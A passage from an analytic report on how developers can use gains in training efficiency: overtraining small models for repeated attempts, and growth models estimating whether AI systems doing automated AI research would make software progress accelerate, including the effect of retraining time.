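The result is the best model for a given pair of budgets, not the best split between them. But the formula also implies a value for the exchange rate c (this step is this report's own derivation). At the best model size, c equals the reduction in L from 1% more training tokens divided by the reduction from 1% more attempts. Each further attempt helps less than the last, so c rises as a developer adds attempts, and it falls as the developer adds training tokens. A heavily overtrained model that makes one attempt would therefore gain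 more from further attempts, while a lightly trained model that makes thousands would gain more from training.

Roberts and colleagues also built a second version that predicts pass@k directly. The average chance of success isn't enough to do this. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving one question on each attempt and no chance of solving another. In ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second, which averages to 45%. Using the average chance of 10% for both questions would instead predict 65%. The second version therefore estimates how the chances are spread across questions, and how the spread changes as the model improves.

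#### The models and the tasks

The experiments used 106 saved models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from an earlier study of compute-optimal training and covered the usual range of tokens per parameter. The other 21 were heavily overtrained models that Roberts and colleagues trained from scratch to check their forecasts.

The tasks were simple so that all the models could attempt them. Four were existing tests: LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, and three sets of science questions (ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA). The other four were new sets of 1,000 short completions each, covering factual knowledge, arithmetic, everyday cause and effect, and the locations of objects. In a typical item, the glasses are in a case, the case is in a handbag, and the model has to say where the glasses are. A model's score on each question was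 the probability it assigned to the correct answer, which determines its chance of success in any number of attempts.

They then used only the 85 ordinary models to forecast the performance of the overtrained ones. The first version of the formula was off by 2.8% on average and the second by 8.4%. Both somewhat overestimated performance, as Sardana and colleagues would have expected from a formula fitted to ordinary runs.

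#### How far the optimum moved

The next table compares the best overtrained model on each task with the compute-optimal one. Each model used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in training and had 2 × 10⁹ FLOP for inference.

| Task | Best overtrained model | pass@k | Compute-optimal model | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37 million | 49.9% | 455 million | 27.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 37 million | 1.4% | 901 million | 0.3% |
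| SciQ | 37 million | 1.2% | 611 million | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy | 149 million | 0.14% | 611 million | 0.07% |
| Factual knowledge | 84 million | 14.6% | 901 million | 5.8% |
| Arithmetic | 37 million | 57.9% | 901 million | 18.4% |
| Cause and effect | 37 million | 8.1% | 901 million | 1.4% |
| Locations | 37 million | 6.0% | 901 million | 1.1% |

The overtrained model did better than the ordinary model on every task and was 4 to 24 times smaller. By the rules of thumb, the model with 37 million parameters was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts, while the 901-million-parameter model could make only one. The largest comparison models were trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, well short of the usual 20, although they were the best ordinary models on those tasks.

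Some of these scores are very low. On ARC-Easy, the overtrained model solves about one question in 700, compared with about one in 1,400 for the other model. The LAMBADA and arithmetic results are better evidence because their scores are far from zero.

Roberts and colleagues extrapolated to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP, with an inference budget equal to one pass through Chinchilla. Both versions of the formula still recommended models much smaller and more overtrained than Hoffmann's rule. They also found that a developer who follows Hoffmann's rule with a fixed inference budget can get worse results from a larger training budget, because the larger model leaves less compute for extra attempts.

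Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on the three sets of science questions, though the best amount of overtraining fell slightly. This drop agrees with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. On SciQ, the overtrained model solved more than five times as many questions as the compute-optimal model before fine-tuning, but the gap narrowed to 66.8% versus 57.6% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

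These results make the choice between a better model and one that takes less compute to run less stark for a developer that has gained training efficiency. If a program can check the answers, the developer can keep its training budget the same and use the gain to overtrain a smaller model. Each attempt then takes less compute, and the system as a whole solves more problems.

### When more training makes attempts less useful

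*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model for longer with cross-entropy loss, the standard objective, can lower the chance that at least one of its many attempts at a problem succeeds.

Cross-entropy loss rewards a model for giving as much probability as possible to the answers in its training data. A model trained this way can become overconfident and give nearly the same answer every time. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After more fine-tuning, it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its success rate has risen from 40% to 50% with one attempt, but fallen from 99% to 50% with ten.

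The proposed remedy is a modified loss that limits the model's confidence. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* reports that this loss improved results on mathematics problems and on formal proofs, where the model searches through a tree of possible steps.

This doesn't conflict with the advice to overtrain, because the two results concern different stages of training. Roberts and colleagues lengthened pre-training on general web text, where a model can rarely memorise a single answer to a particular question. The overconfidence arises in fine-tuning on questions with known answers. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned every model for the same number of steps, so they didn't test whether more fine-tuning would have reduced pass@k.

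A developer could follow both recommendations by pre-training a small model for a long time and then fine-tuning it with a loss that keeps its answers varied. It is less clear whether heavy pre-training also reduces variety enough to matter. The comparison above gave the most overtrained models no more than 27 attempts, and a lack of variety does more harm when a developer plans to use thousands.

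### Thinking time in AI research

All of these experiments score answers to short questions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses and interprets machine learning experiments, which is closer to research output.

*TasteVal* has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training text for a small language model. The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the results, and the researcher decides what to do next. The coding agent is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt has 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip, and up to 120 hours in total. The researcher's own thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

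Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the experiment compute that the baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by what the model needs. If the expert reaches that score in 40 hours and the model in 20, the multiplier is 2. If their final scores differ, the comparison uses the lower one, which both have reached. For models far above or below human level, Jaffe and Sherburn make the comparison with another model closer to that level and multiply the ratios.

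The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). To test the effect of more inference, Jaffe and Sherburn ran the older Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, called Super-Think, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished.

| Opus 5.0 setting | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the expert's |
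|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Medium effort | 0.97 | 0.58 to 1.81 | 1.07 |
| Maximum effort | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Maximum effort with Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.47 to 2.96 | 1.29 |

The multiplier rose with the number of tokens at every step. With Super-Think, the model often wrote numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the conditions for stopping it early. It also searched the literature more widely.

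The gain from the last step is less certain than it appears in the table. In a direct comparison on six tasks, Super-Think was 1.38 times as efficient as maximum effort alone, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have helped. It also increased the total cost of a run by 53%.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of an Opus 5.5 run at $282, and Super-Think cost 42% more. The two percentages imply roughly $400 for a Super-Think run and $260 for Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, a difference of $140. On these tasks, a multiplier of 1.38 would save about 11 of the 40 hours on the chip, worth $28 at their price of $2.50 an hour. If the proportional saving were the same for larger experiments, the extra thinking would pay for itself once each experiment used more than about five chips.

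This is an exchange between inference and experiment compute, and it doesn't give a value for c. But the comparison with Opus 5.5 is relevant to whether to build a better model, because Opus 5.0 with Super-Think did about as well but cost more to run. The amount of compute Anthropic used to train Opus 5.5 isn't public, so it isn't possible to calculate how many runs it would take for the savings to cover the cost of training. Forecasters can also use the multiplier in growth models of AI research, since it measures the value of a better researcher in units of compute.

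### From short questions to long tasks

The experiments on overtraining used very small models. Roberts and colleagues used at most about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's training compute, and their forecasts extrapolate to nearly 400,000 times that amount. The basic reason to use a smaller model is that it can make more attempts, which is true at any scale. The best amount of overtraining is much less certain, especially since both studies that trained heavily overtrained models found that ordinary scaling laws overestimated these models' performance.

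Most of the evidence also depends on knowing which answers are right. A score such as pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, but a developer without a reliable checker still has to find the correct attempt. Snell and colleagues first tried to train their reward model on a public set of human ratings. Even simple repeated sampling then produced answers that scored well without being correct, so they had to generate new training data. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring function and validation data from four tasks. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

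Counting compute also doesn't fully capture the time and memory needed to run a model. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) observes that research on extra inference generally optimizes the use of compute rather than the performance of the whole system. Twenty-seven attempts by a small model may use the same FLOP as one by a large model, but the time and memory they take depend on how well the chips can process them together. The formula for attempts also assumes that all attempts are the same length, although a weaker model may need to write more.

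Finally, repeated sampling is very different from long agent work, in which each step builds on the last. Suppose that a larger model gets 99% of steps right and a smaller one 97%, and that any mistake ruins the task. On a task with 100 steps, the smaller model needs about 9 attempts to match a single attempt by the larger one. With 300 steps, it needs about 470. These figures are an original calculation that assumes mistakes are independent. Longer tasks would therefore favour training a better model. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which reduces this effect. Nobody has yet measured c on tasks of this kind.

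## Models of research output: more copies or a more capable model

When AI systems do AI research, an efficiency gain also affects how soon the next gain arrives. A developer with a fixed number of chips can use the gain to run more AI researchers or to train better ones, which then find further gains. Forecasters model this loop to find out whether progress would speed up or slow down. The answer depends on how much extra research each use provides.

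### A research staff that grows only in number

Eth and Davidson start with a toy model in which every gain goes to more copies. All the AI researchers are equally able, and each writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, running each researcher takes half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many. Each doubling takes more papers than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

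Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version and 1.5 times as many in the other. The table extends both versions to a fourth doubling using these ratios.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (3× each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5× each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
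| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last but the staff only doubles, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If it takes only 1.5 times as many papers, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. With a first doubling of 2 months, even an endless series of doublings would then take only 8 months in total (2 ÷ (1 − 0.75)). In this model, efficiency becomes infinite at that point, but real progress would slow down before then as it approached physical limits.

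The two versions differ in r, the returns to software research. In the 3× version, total research has to triple for each doubling of efficiency, so r is 0.63 (1 divided by the base-2 logarithm of 3). In the 1.5× version, r is 1.71. If the number of papers needed doubled each time, r would be 1 and every doubling of efficiency would take 2 months.

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

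The toy model leaves out the option of training a better model, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge. An original calculation shows that including it can make progress accelerate in the 3× version. Suppose the developer uses each gain to train a model that does as much research as four of the old copies, instead of running two copies. The second gain still takes 6 papers, but the staff does the work of four, so it takes 1.5 months. The third takes 18 papers with the work of 16, or 1.1 months. Each gain arrives faster than the last, even though research gets harder as quickly as before. The times are the same as in the 1.5× version, with the same limit at 8 months.

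### Davidson and Houlden's law of motion

In the toy model, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden drop this assumption and treat experiment compute as a separate input. They also allow for better models by counting software as doubled when an improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

Write S for the level of software, L for the amount of thinking the AI researchers do, and X for experiment compute. In simplified notation, the law of motion is:

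growth rate of S = constant × L^p × X^q / S^d

The exponents p and q measure how much the pace responds to extra thinking and extra experiment compute, while d measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. X stays fixed, and L grows in proportion to S because AI systems do all the research. The growth rate is therefore proportional to S^(p − d), so progress accelerates if p is larger than d. The ratio p/d is called r.

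Davidson and Houlden's median values correspond to p = 0.3 and d = 0.25, so r is 1.2. Each time software doubles, the extra thinking raises the pace by 23% and the harder problems lower it by 16%, for a net increase of only about 3.5%. The same r would increase the pace by 12% in the toy model, because extra copies lose none of their value there.

They also assume that r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software hits its limits. At their median values, r would drop below 1 after about seven doublings, when software was about 160 times as good as at the start (calculated from their assumptions), and progress would then begin to slow.

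To get a forecast, Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values. They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as its recent pace, with a median of 8. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

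### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing the growth of software with the growth of the human research effort behind it. The starting point for Davidson and Houlden is Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision, which means that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. The range around that figure is wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch AI's central estimates for four other areas:

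- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best solution under a set of constraints
- 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems

An estimate for software research must also account for what developers do with gains in training efficiency. If they only run more copies of the same model, the adjustments for inference described earlier first lower Davidson and Houlden's estimate from 1.4 to about 1, then bring it to between 1 and 2.

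If developers train better models, the estimate takes a different route:

| Step | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better models are worth more than extra copies | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further improvements | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
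| Improvements become harder to find before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months while hardware was growing. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of accuracy and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Growing hardware may have let researchers make the easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't do with a fixed stock of chips.

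The last step assumes that r falls by a tenth of its starting value for each OOM of progress, and that about three OOMs will come before 2030. Davidson and Houlden then use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 around the median of 1.2. Their distribution gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

Eth and Davidson had reached a similar range by the same kind of reasoning. They put r between 1 and 4 with post-training and better models included, and lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. The agreement between the two papers is weak support, since they share an author and much of their data.

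Davidson and Houlden conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without better models. However, their estimate for copies alone leaves out the last three steps in the table, which together reduce r by 70%. The same reduction would lower their range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6 (an original calculation), and progress would slow from the start. The reduction may be too large for this case, because some ways of making inference more efficient need few large experiments. But the two estimates aren't comparable unless the same steps are applied to both, and then the case for acceleration depends on better models.

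Without the doubling for better models, the median r in the main estimate would be 0.6 instead of 1.2. The multiplier for better models has to be at least 1.7 for the median r to reach 1.

### How many copies a better model is worth

Davidson and Houlden base the factor of 2 on two kinds of evidence. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency, used to build a better model, is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies. Studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden say they give more weight to the experiments, but 2 is only slightly below the average of the two figures, 2.1.

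Each figure has two parts, according to a note in the paper. Doubling training efficiency lets the developer train a model with twice the effective compute, which raises the output from each unit of inference compute by 1.2 doublings in the toy experiments and 2 in the human studies. The new model also takes less compute to run than an equally good model built with the old methods, by a factor of √2, which adds half a doubling to each figure.

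The larger part is the exchange rate c, the amount of inference compute that a better-trained model saves for the same output. The extra half doubling is the saving from a gain balanced between parameters and data. It would be zero if the gain were only in data, and a full doubling if the gain were only in parameters.

A fourfold gain is two doublings, so the developer could choose between:

| Use of a fourfold gain in training efficiency | Research output, in copies of the old model |
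|---|---|
| Same model, more copies | 2 to 4 |
| Better model, using the toy experiments (1.7) | 11 |
| Better model, using the median (2) | 16 |
| Better model, using the human studies (2.5) | 32 |

The top row leaves out the training compute the developer would save. If training and inference had equal compute, moving the saved three-quarters of training compute to inference would raise the range to between 3.5 and 7 copies, but the better model would still be ahead (an original calculation).

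The evidence behind the conversion is thin. The paper doesn't describe the experiments or the productivity studies, but refers to an online working document. The experimental value of 1.2 equals the average Jones measured in the board game Hex, where the rate was lower near perfect play. Games also have exact rules and a clear winner, while much of research is deciding what to try.

Human studies cover work that is closer to research, but people's training compute isn't measured. To use these studies, a forecaster has to decide what difference in ability between two people corresponds to a doubling of training. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds roughly 30 IQ points. That is two standard deviations, or the difference between an average person and someone in the top 2 to 3%. If the true figure were 15 points, a productivity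 estimate based on it would be about 1 instead of 2. Productive people may also have better colleagues, equipment and projects, so studies that don't adjust for this would overstate the effect of ability.

In an online discussion of the same question, Davidson gives a wider range of one to two doublings of output per unit of inference compute for each doubling of training compute. He estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of cognitive labour, counting the additional saving in inference.

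The history of AI also supports the direction of the adjustment, though not its size. Eth and Davidson point out that most of AI's growing economic importance over the past decade came from new capabilities rather than from existing ones that needed less compute. But this evidence concerns what customers value, and a company that automates its research could well have different needs.

The conversion is less reliable for large gains. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give a developer 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. They describe the resulting gap in ability between each AI researcher and the top human expert as about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

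At 1.7 doublings of copies per doubling of training efficiency, a millionfold gain in training efficiency would be equivalent to about 16 billion times as many copies. With the paper's discount for parallel work, the extra copies and speed account for a factor of only about 10,000. Greater ability would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.6 million, which is equivalent to thinking about 5,000 times as fast (an original calculation). Such an advantage is hard to rule out for AI systems far more capable than any human, but experiments on small models can't establish it. The 1.7 rate is more believable for a fourfold gain.

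### Why copies are worth less than speed

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the pace of research. Some work has to happen in order, because the result of one experiment determines the next. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate each other's ideas and spend time coordinating. A researcher who thinks twice as fast does the same steps in the same order in half the time, with no added duplication or coordination.

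Davidson and Houlden assume that having n times as many copies is equivalent to thinking n^0.6 times as fast, so thinking 30 times as fast is equivalent to having about 290 times as many copies. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their median version of the model, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of 15. Both effects are smaller than 30 partly because the researchers also need experiments.

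Nobody has measured the exponent well. In the online discussion before the paper, Davidson preferred about 0.4 and reported that Tamay Besiroglu, who has studied research returns at Epoch AI, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. These values look odd when applied to large differences in the number of researchers. With an exponent of 0.4, 1,000 average researchers would accomplish only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, or four times as fast with an exponent of 0.2. Greenblatt finds this very implausible, but he accepts that 1,000 researchers might be worth 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is also an exponent of 0.4. The exponent may be lower for large groups than for small ones.

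A lower exponent makes extra copies less useful but doesn't necessarily make acceleration less likely. Davidson notes that a lower exponent also reduces the estimated growth in past human research effort, so each unit of that effort must have produced more progress. AI improvements lose less of their value because part of their benefit is speed.

Davidson and Houlden count a doubling of output per unit of compute as a doubling of the number of copies. But if a better model doubles its output by getting twice as much from each step of thinking, the improvement is more like a doubling of speed. With an exponent of 0.6 on the number of copies, doubling speed would be worth as much as having 3.2 times as many copies, rather than twice as many. Their conversion may therefore undervalue improvements of this kind.

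In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the simpler assumption that extra inference compute goes to running more instances of AI systems. Running more instances works well for tasks that divide into independent pieces. A tenfold increase in instances would speed up research about fivefold with an exponent of 0.7, or about 2.5-fold with an exponent of 0.4. A developer could often do better by using some of the compute to let each system think faster or for longer.

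Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that early AI systems doing research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. In that case, reducing the compute needed for inference would let the same hardware do the work of more people, even if the model were no better.

### Greenblatt's formula

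Greenblatt's approach separates the three ways in which a new model can provide more research:

increase in research labour = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed increase)^0.3 × (productivity per token)

The cost reduction is how much less compute a token takes, and productivity is how much useful work each token does. The exponents follow from the diminishing returns to parallel work. If each token takes one-sixth as much compute and each copy runs twice as fast, the same chips can run three times as many copies. With an exponent of 0.7 for parallel work, labour rises by a factor of 2 × 3^0.7 = 6^0.7 × 2^0.3, or about 4.3.

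Greenblatt thinks it is usually somewhat easier to make an existing capability cheaper than to improve training efficiency at the frontier. He guesses that the research effort needed to double training efficiency could instead make inference 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times cheaper.

Cheaper models also tend to be faster. A transformer processes each token through its layers one after another. If a developer shrinks the network's depth and width in proportion, the number of parameters falls with the cube of the number of layers. A model with an eighth of the parameters then has half as many layers, so it can produce tokens about twice as fast. Greenblatt therefore takes the speed increase to be the cube root of the cost reduction.

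He leaves out productivity per token, so the result covers only cheaper and faster copies. The cost reduction has an exponent of 0.7, and the accompanying speedup adds 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, for a total of 0.8. Multiplying by the 1.25 from the first step gives 1, so a fourfold gain in training efficiency is worth four times as much research labour, measured in speed.

Greenblatt calls the exact result a coincidence and is unsure about the 1.25. He considers anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible. One reason is that past falls in inference cost came partly from training small models for longer. The table applies his range to a fourfold gain. The last column converts labour into copies, using the same discount for parallel work (an original calculation).

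| Exponent for inference cost | Inference becomes cheaper by | Each copy runs faster by | Research labour, measured in speed | Equivalent copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.2× |
| 1.25 | 5.7× | 1.8× | 4× | 7.2× |
| 2 | 16× | 2.5× | 9.2× | 24× |

The exponent linking training efficiency to labour therefore ranges from 0.4 to 1.6. Greenblatt raised his central estimate slightly to 1.1, because a developer could also work on speed and productivity per token. He later raised it to about 2, after Davidson argued that more capable models were worth much more than this estimate implied.

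This exponent has a large effect on whether progress accelerates. Greenblatt roughly estimates that in recent years algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, while experiment compute grew fourfold and research labour 1.6-fold. He gives labour a weight of 0.6 and compute 0.4. In a corrected version of his calculation, these figures imply that doubling labour and compute together produces 1.5 doublings of training efficiency. Doubling labour alone produces 0.6 of that, or 0.9 doublings.

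Multiplying that 0.9 by the exponent linking training efficiency to labour gives r. It is 0.4 at the bottom of Greenblatt's range, 0.9 at his first estimate, 1.4 at the top of the range and 1.8 at his later estimate. This calculation doesn't rely on the computer vision data, but it has the same weakness, which is that whether progress slows down or accelerates depends on how much a better model is worth.

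### The estimates on one scale

All of these approaches can express the value of a fourfold gain as an equivalent number of copies of the old model. The table assumes a balanced gain and sets c, the exchange rate from the theory of training and inference, to 1. The better model is then worth four copies because of its extra effective compute, and this doubles to eight because it takes less compute to run than an equally good model built with the old methods.

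| Use of the gain | Basis | Equivalent copies |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | Savings that carry over from training to inference | 2 to 4 |
| Cheaper and faster copies | Greenblatt's formula | 7, with a range from 2 to 24 |
| Better model | Exchange rate c = 1 | 8 |
| Better model | Toy experiments and human productivity | 11 to 32 |

The estimates for copies differ partly because they measure different things. The range of 2 to 4 covers the improvement in inference that comes as a by-product of a gain in training efficiency. Greenblatt estimates what researchers could achieve if they worked on inference cost instead. The lower range suits a developer that already has a new training method, while Greenblatt's estimate suits one deciding what its researchers should work on next. His estimate makes copies look much more competitive. It also counts the benefit of speed, which the lower range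 leaves out.

The two estimates for a better model differ only in c. The theory and Villalobos and Atkinson's survey put c near 1, or a little below 1 when a developer adds training to save inference. Davidson and Houlden's evidence puts it at 1.2 to 2. The next table, calculated for this report, shows how r in their main estimate would change with c if every other step stayed the same.

| c | r with a balanced gain | r with a gain only in the use of data |
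|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Progress on fixed hardware would slow slightly if c were 1 and speed up if c were 1.5. No experiment on language models has measured c precisely enough to tell these values apart. If most gains come from better use of data, as the weak evidence for language models suggests, c would have to reach about 1.7 for progress to speed up.

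The measured values of c could be too low for research. Experiments can only compare a weaker model with a stronger one on tasks that both can do, while some research problems may be beyond the weaker one. A model that makes fewer mistakes at each step also has an advantage on long projects. But a more capable model still has to wait for experiments, and Davidson and Houlden chose the size of their reduction for this by judgement.

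*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns to AI research are high enough for progress to accelerate. It attributes much of the uncertainty to weak data and to models that may have the wrong form. Economists developed these models for whole economies, where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research effort would grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years, so even a model that fits the past well could fail.

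The post calls for targeted experiments. One could give the same research task to a single strong model and to teams of copies of a weaker model. Each side would get the same total inference compute and number of experiments. *TasteVal* has already measured how much experiment compute a better AI researcher saves, but each run used only one researcher. Varying the team size would show how many copies of the weaker model it takes to match the stronger one, and whether any number is enough.

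## Models of research output: retraining time and compute for experiments

The growth models of research output assume a software improvement takes effect at once and the compute for experiments stays the same. In practice, a better training method helps only after the developer trains a new model with it, and AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A developer can use an efficiency gain to ease either limit, by shortening its training runs or running more experiments.

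### Shorter training runs

It takes about three months to train a leading model. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, Davidson considers whether this delay would stop progress from accelerating. He measures acceleration by how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Ignoring retraining, he roughly estimates that this takes five doublings.

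He then divides the work on each new generation into two steps, improving the software and training the model. To double the overall pace, the developer has to halve the time for both. Suppose improving the software takes 12 months and training takes 3, so a generation takes 15 months. After five doublings of software, the AI researchers can make the same improvements in 6 months. Training still takes 3 months, so a generation takes 9 months rather than 7.5. The developer can get to 7.5 months by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes 1.5 months on the same chips.

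The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, with five going towards better models and one towards a shorter training run. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% more software progress.

Retraining always adds one to the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, so it matters more when progress accelerates quickly. If that number were 20, one more would hardly matter. In Davidson's most aggressive scenario, retraining raises it from one to two, and half of all the gains would then go towards shorter training runs.

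The argument assumes that the same chips can work on a smaller training run without losing speed. If developers can't divide the work among enough chips, retraining could delay progress much more. Davidson also assumes that developers improve their software and train models one after the other. In practice they can keep improving their software while a model trains, which could shorten the delay.

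Davidson lists quantisation, better prompts and better use of tools as improvements that don't need a new training run, and thinks such gains could allow very fast progress. Avoiding retraining is an advantage for inference efficiency when progress is fast. A developer can apply many inference techniques to an existing model, but a gain that comes from a smaller model has to wait for the next training run.

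### A sudden start with long training runs

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models, which show a much longer delay. In both models, a developer has just finished a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, the resulting AI system can do all of the developer's AI research, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today.

In the model without retraining, the developer uses all this compute to look for better algorithms, and each discovery helps immediately. With retraining, the developer uses half for research and half to keep training the AI system. The system's productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute. This total grows slowly at first, because the first 100 days of training account for much of it. It reaches 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP after 60 days, 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200 days.

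The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good in each model. Real progress would reach a limit before then, so only the comparison between the columns is informative.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
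| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson's main example is the second row, where retraining increases the time from about 5 months to 16. By the simple argument, the pace would double after four doublings of software instead of three, which would lengthen the time by only about a third.

The difference comes from the length of the first run. In the simple argument, the developer gradually shortens its training runs as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about 10 days by the time progress was ten times as fast. The spreadsheets assume that full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days, so retraining causes a long delay before the better algorithms have much effect. With a first run of 30 days, the total time is usually about twice as long as without retraining, rather than three times. The model with retraining also leaves only half the compute for research,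 which may explain some of the remaining gap.

Davidson concludes that if training still takes about three months when AI research becomes fully automated, a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months, unless large gains are possible without retraining. A developer that expected full automation could therefore benefit from shortening its training runs beforehand, even if this made its models somewhat less capable.

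### Retraining in the larger growth model

Davidson and Houlden added the same extra doubling to their growth model of AI research. In the original version, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p measures how much the pace responds to extra thinking.

If software must double N times before the pace of progress doubles, the exponent is −1/N, and retraining changes it to −1/(N + 1). Their explanation contains a sign error because it equates 1/N with p(1/r − 1), which is negative when progress accelerates. The correct form is p(1 − 1/r) = 1/N, which they use in a later appendix. Their final formula still has the right sign for both accelerating and slowing progress.

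The next table is an original calculation from that formula.

| r | p | Time for each doubling, relative to the last, without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 15% longer | 12% longer |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.4% shorter | 3.2% shorter |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 12% shorter | 10% shorter |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 26% shorter | 19% shorter |

Retraining has almost no effect at their median values (second row), because progress accelerates so slowly that N is 20. The estimate of five doublings comes from an r of 2.5, which Davidson and Houlden describe as close to their median for the cases where progress accelerates. The median for those cases is about 1.9 in the distribution they use, which would make N about 7 (calculated from their range).

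The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress, the chances were 19% and 17%. Random variation between simulations can account for at least part of these differences, since the main results, also without retraining, were 57% and 18%.

Retraining also makes progress slow down less quickly in the model, because the developer can lengthen its training runs again. In about 42% of the simulations, r is below 1 from the start, and in the others it eventually falls below 1. The two effects of retraining partly cancel. But this version of the model assumes that training time and the pace of progress have always changed together, so it leaves out the delay from a sudden start with a 100-day training run.

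### Less experiment compute for each researcher

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest feedback loop as one that only adds AI researchers on fixed hardware. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and compute for experiments stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for testing ideas.

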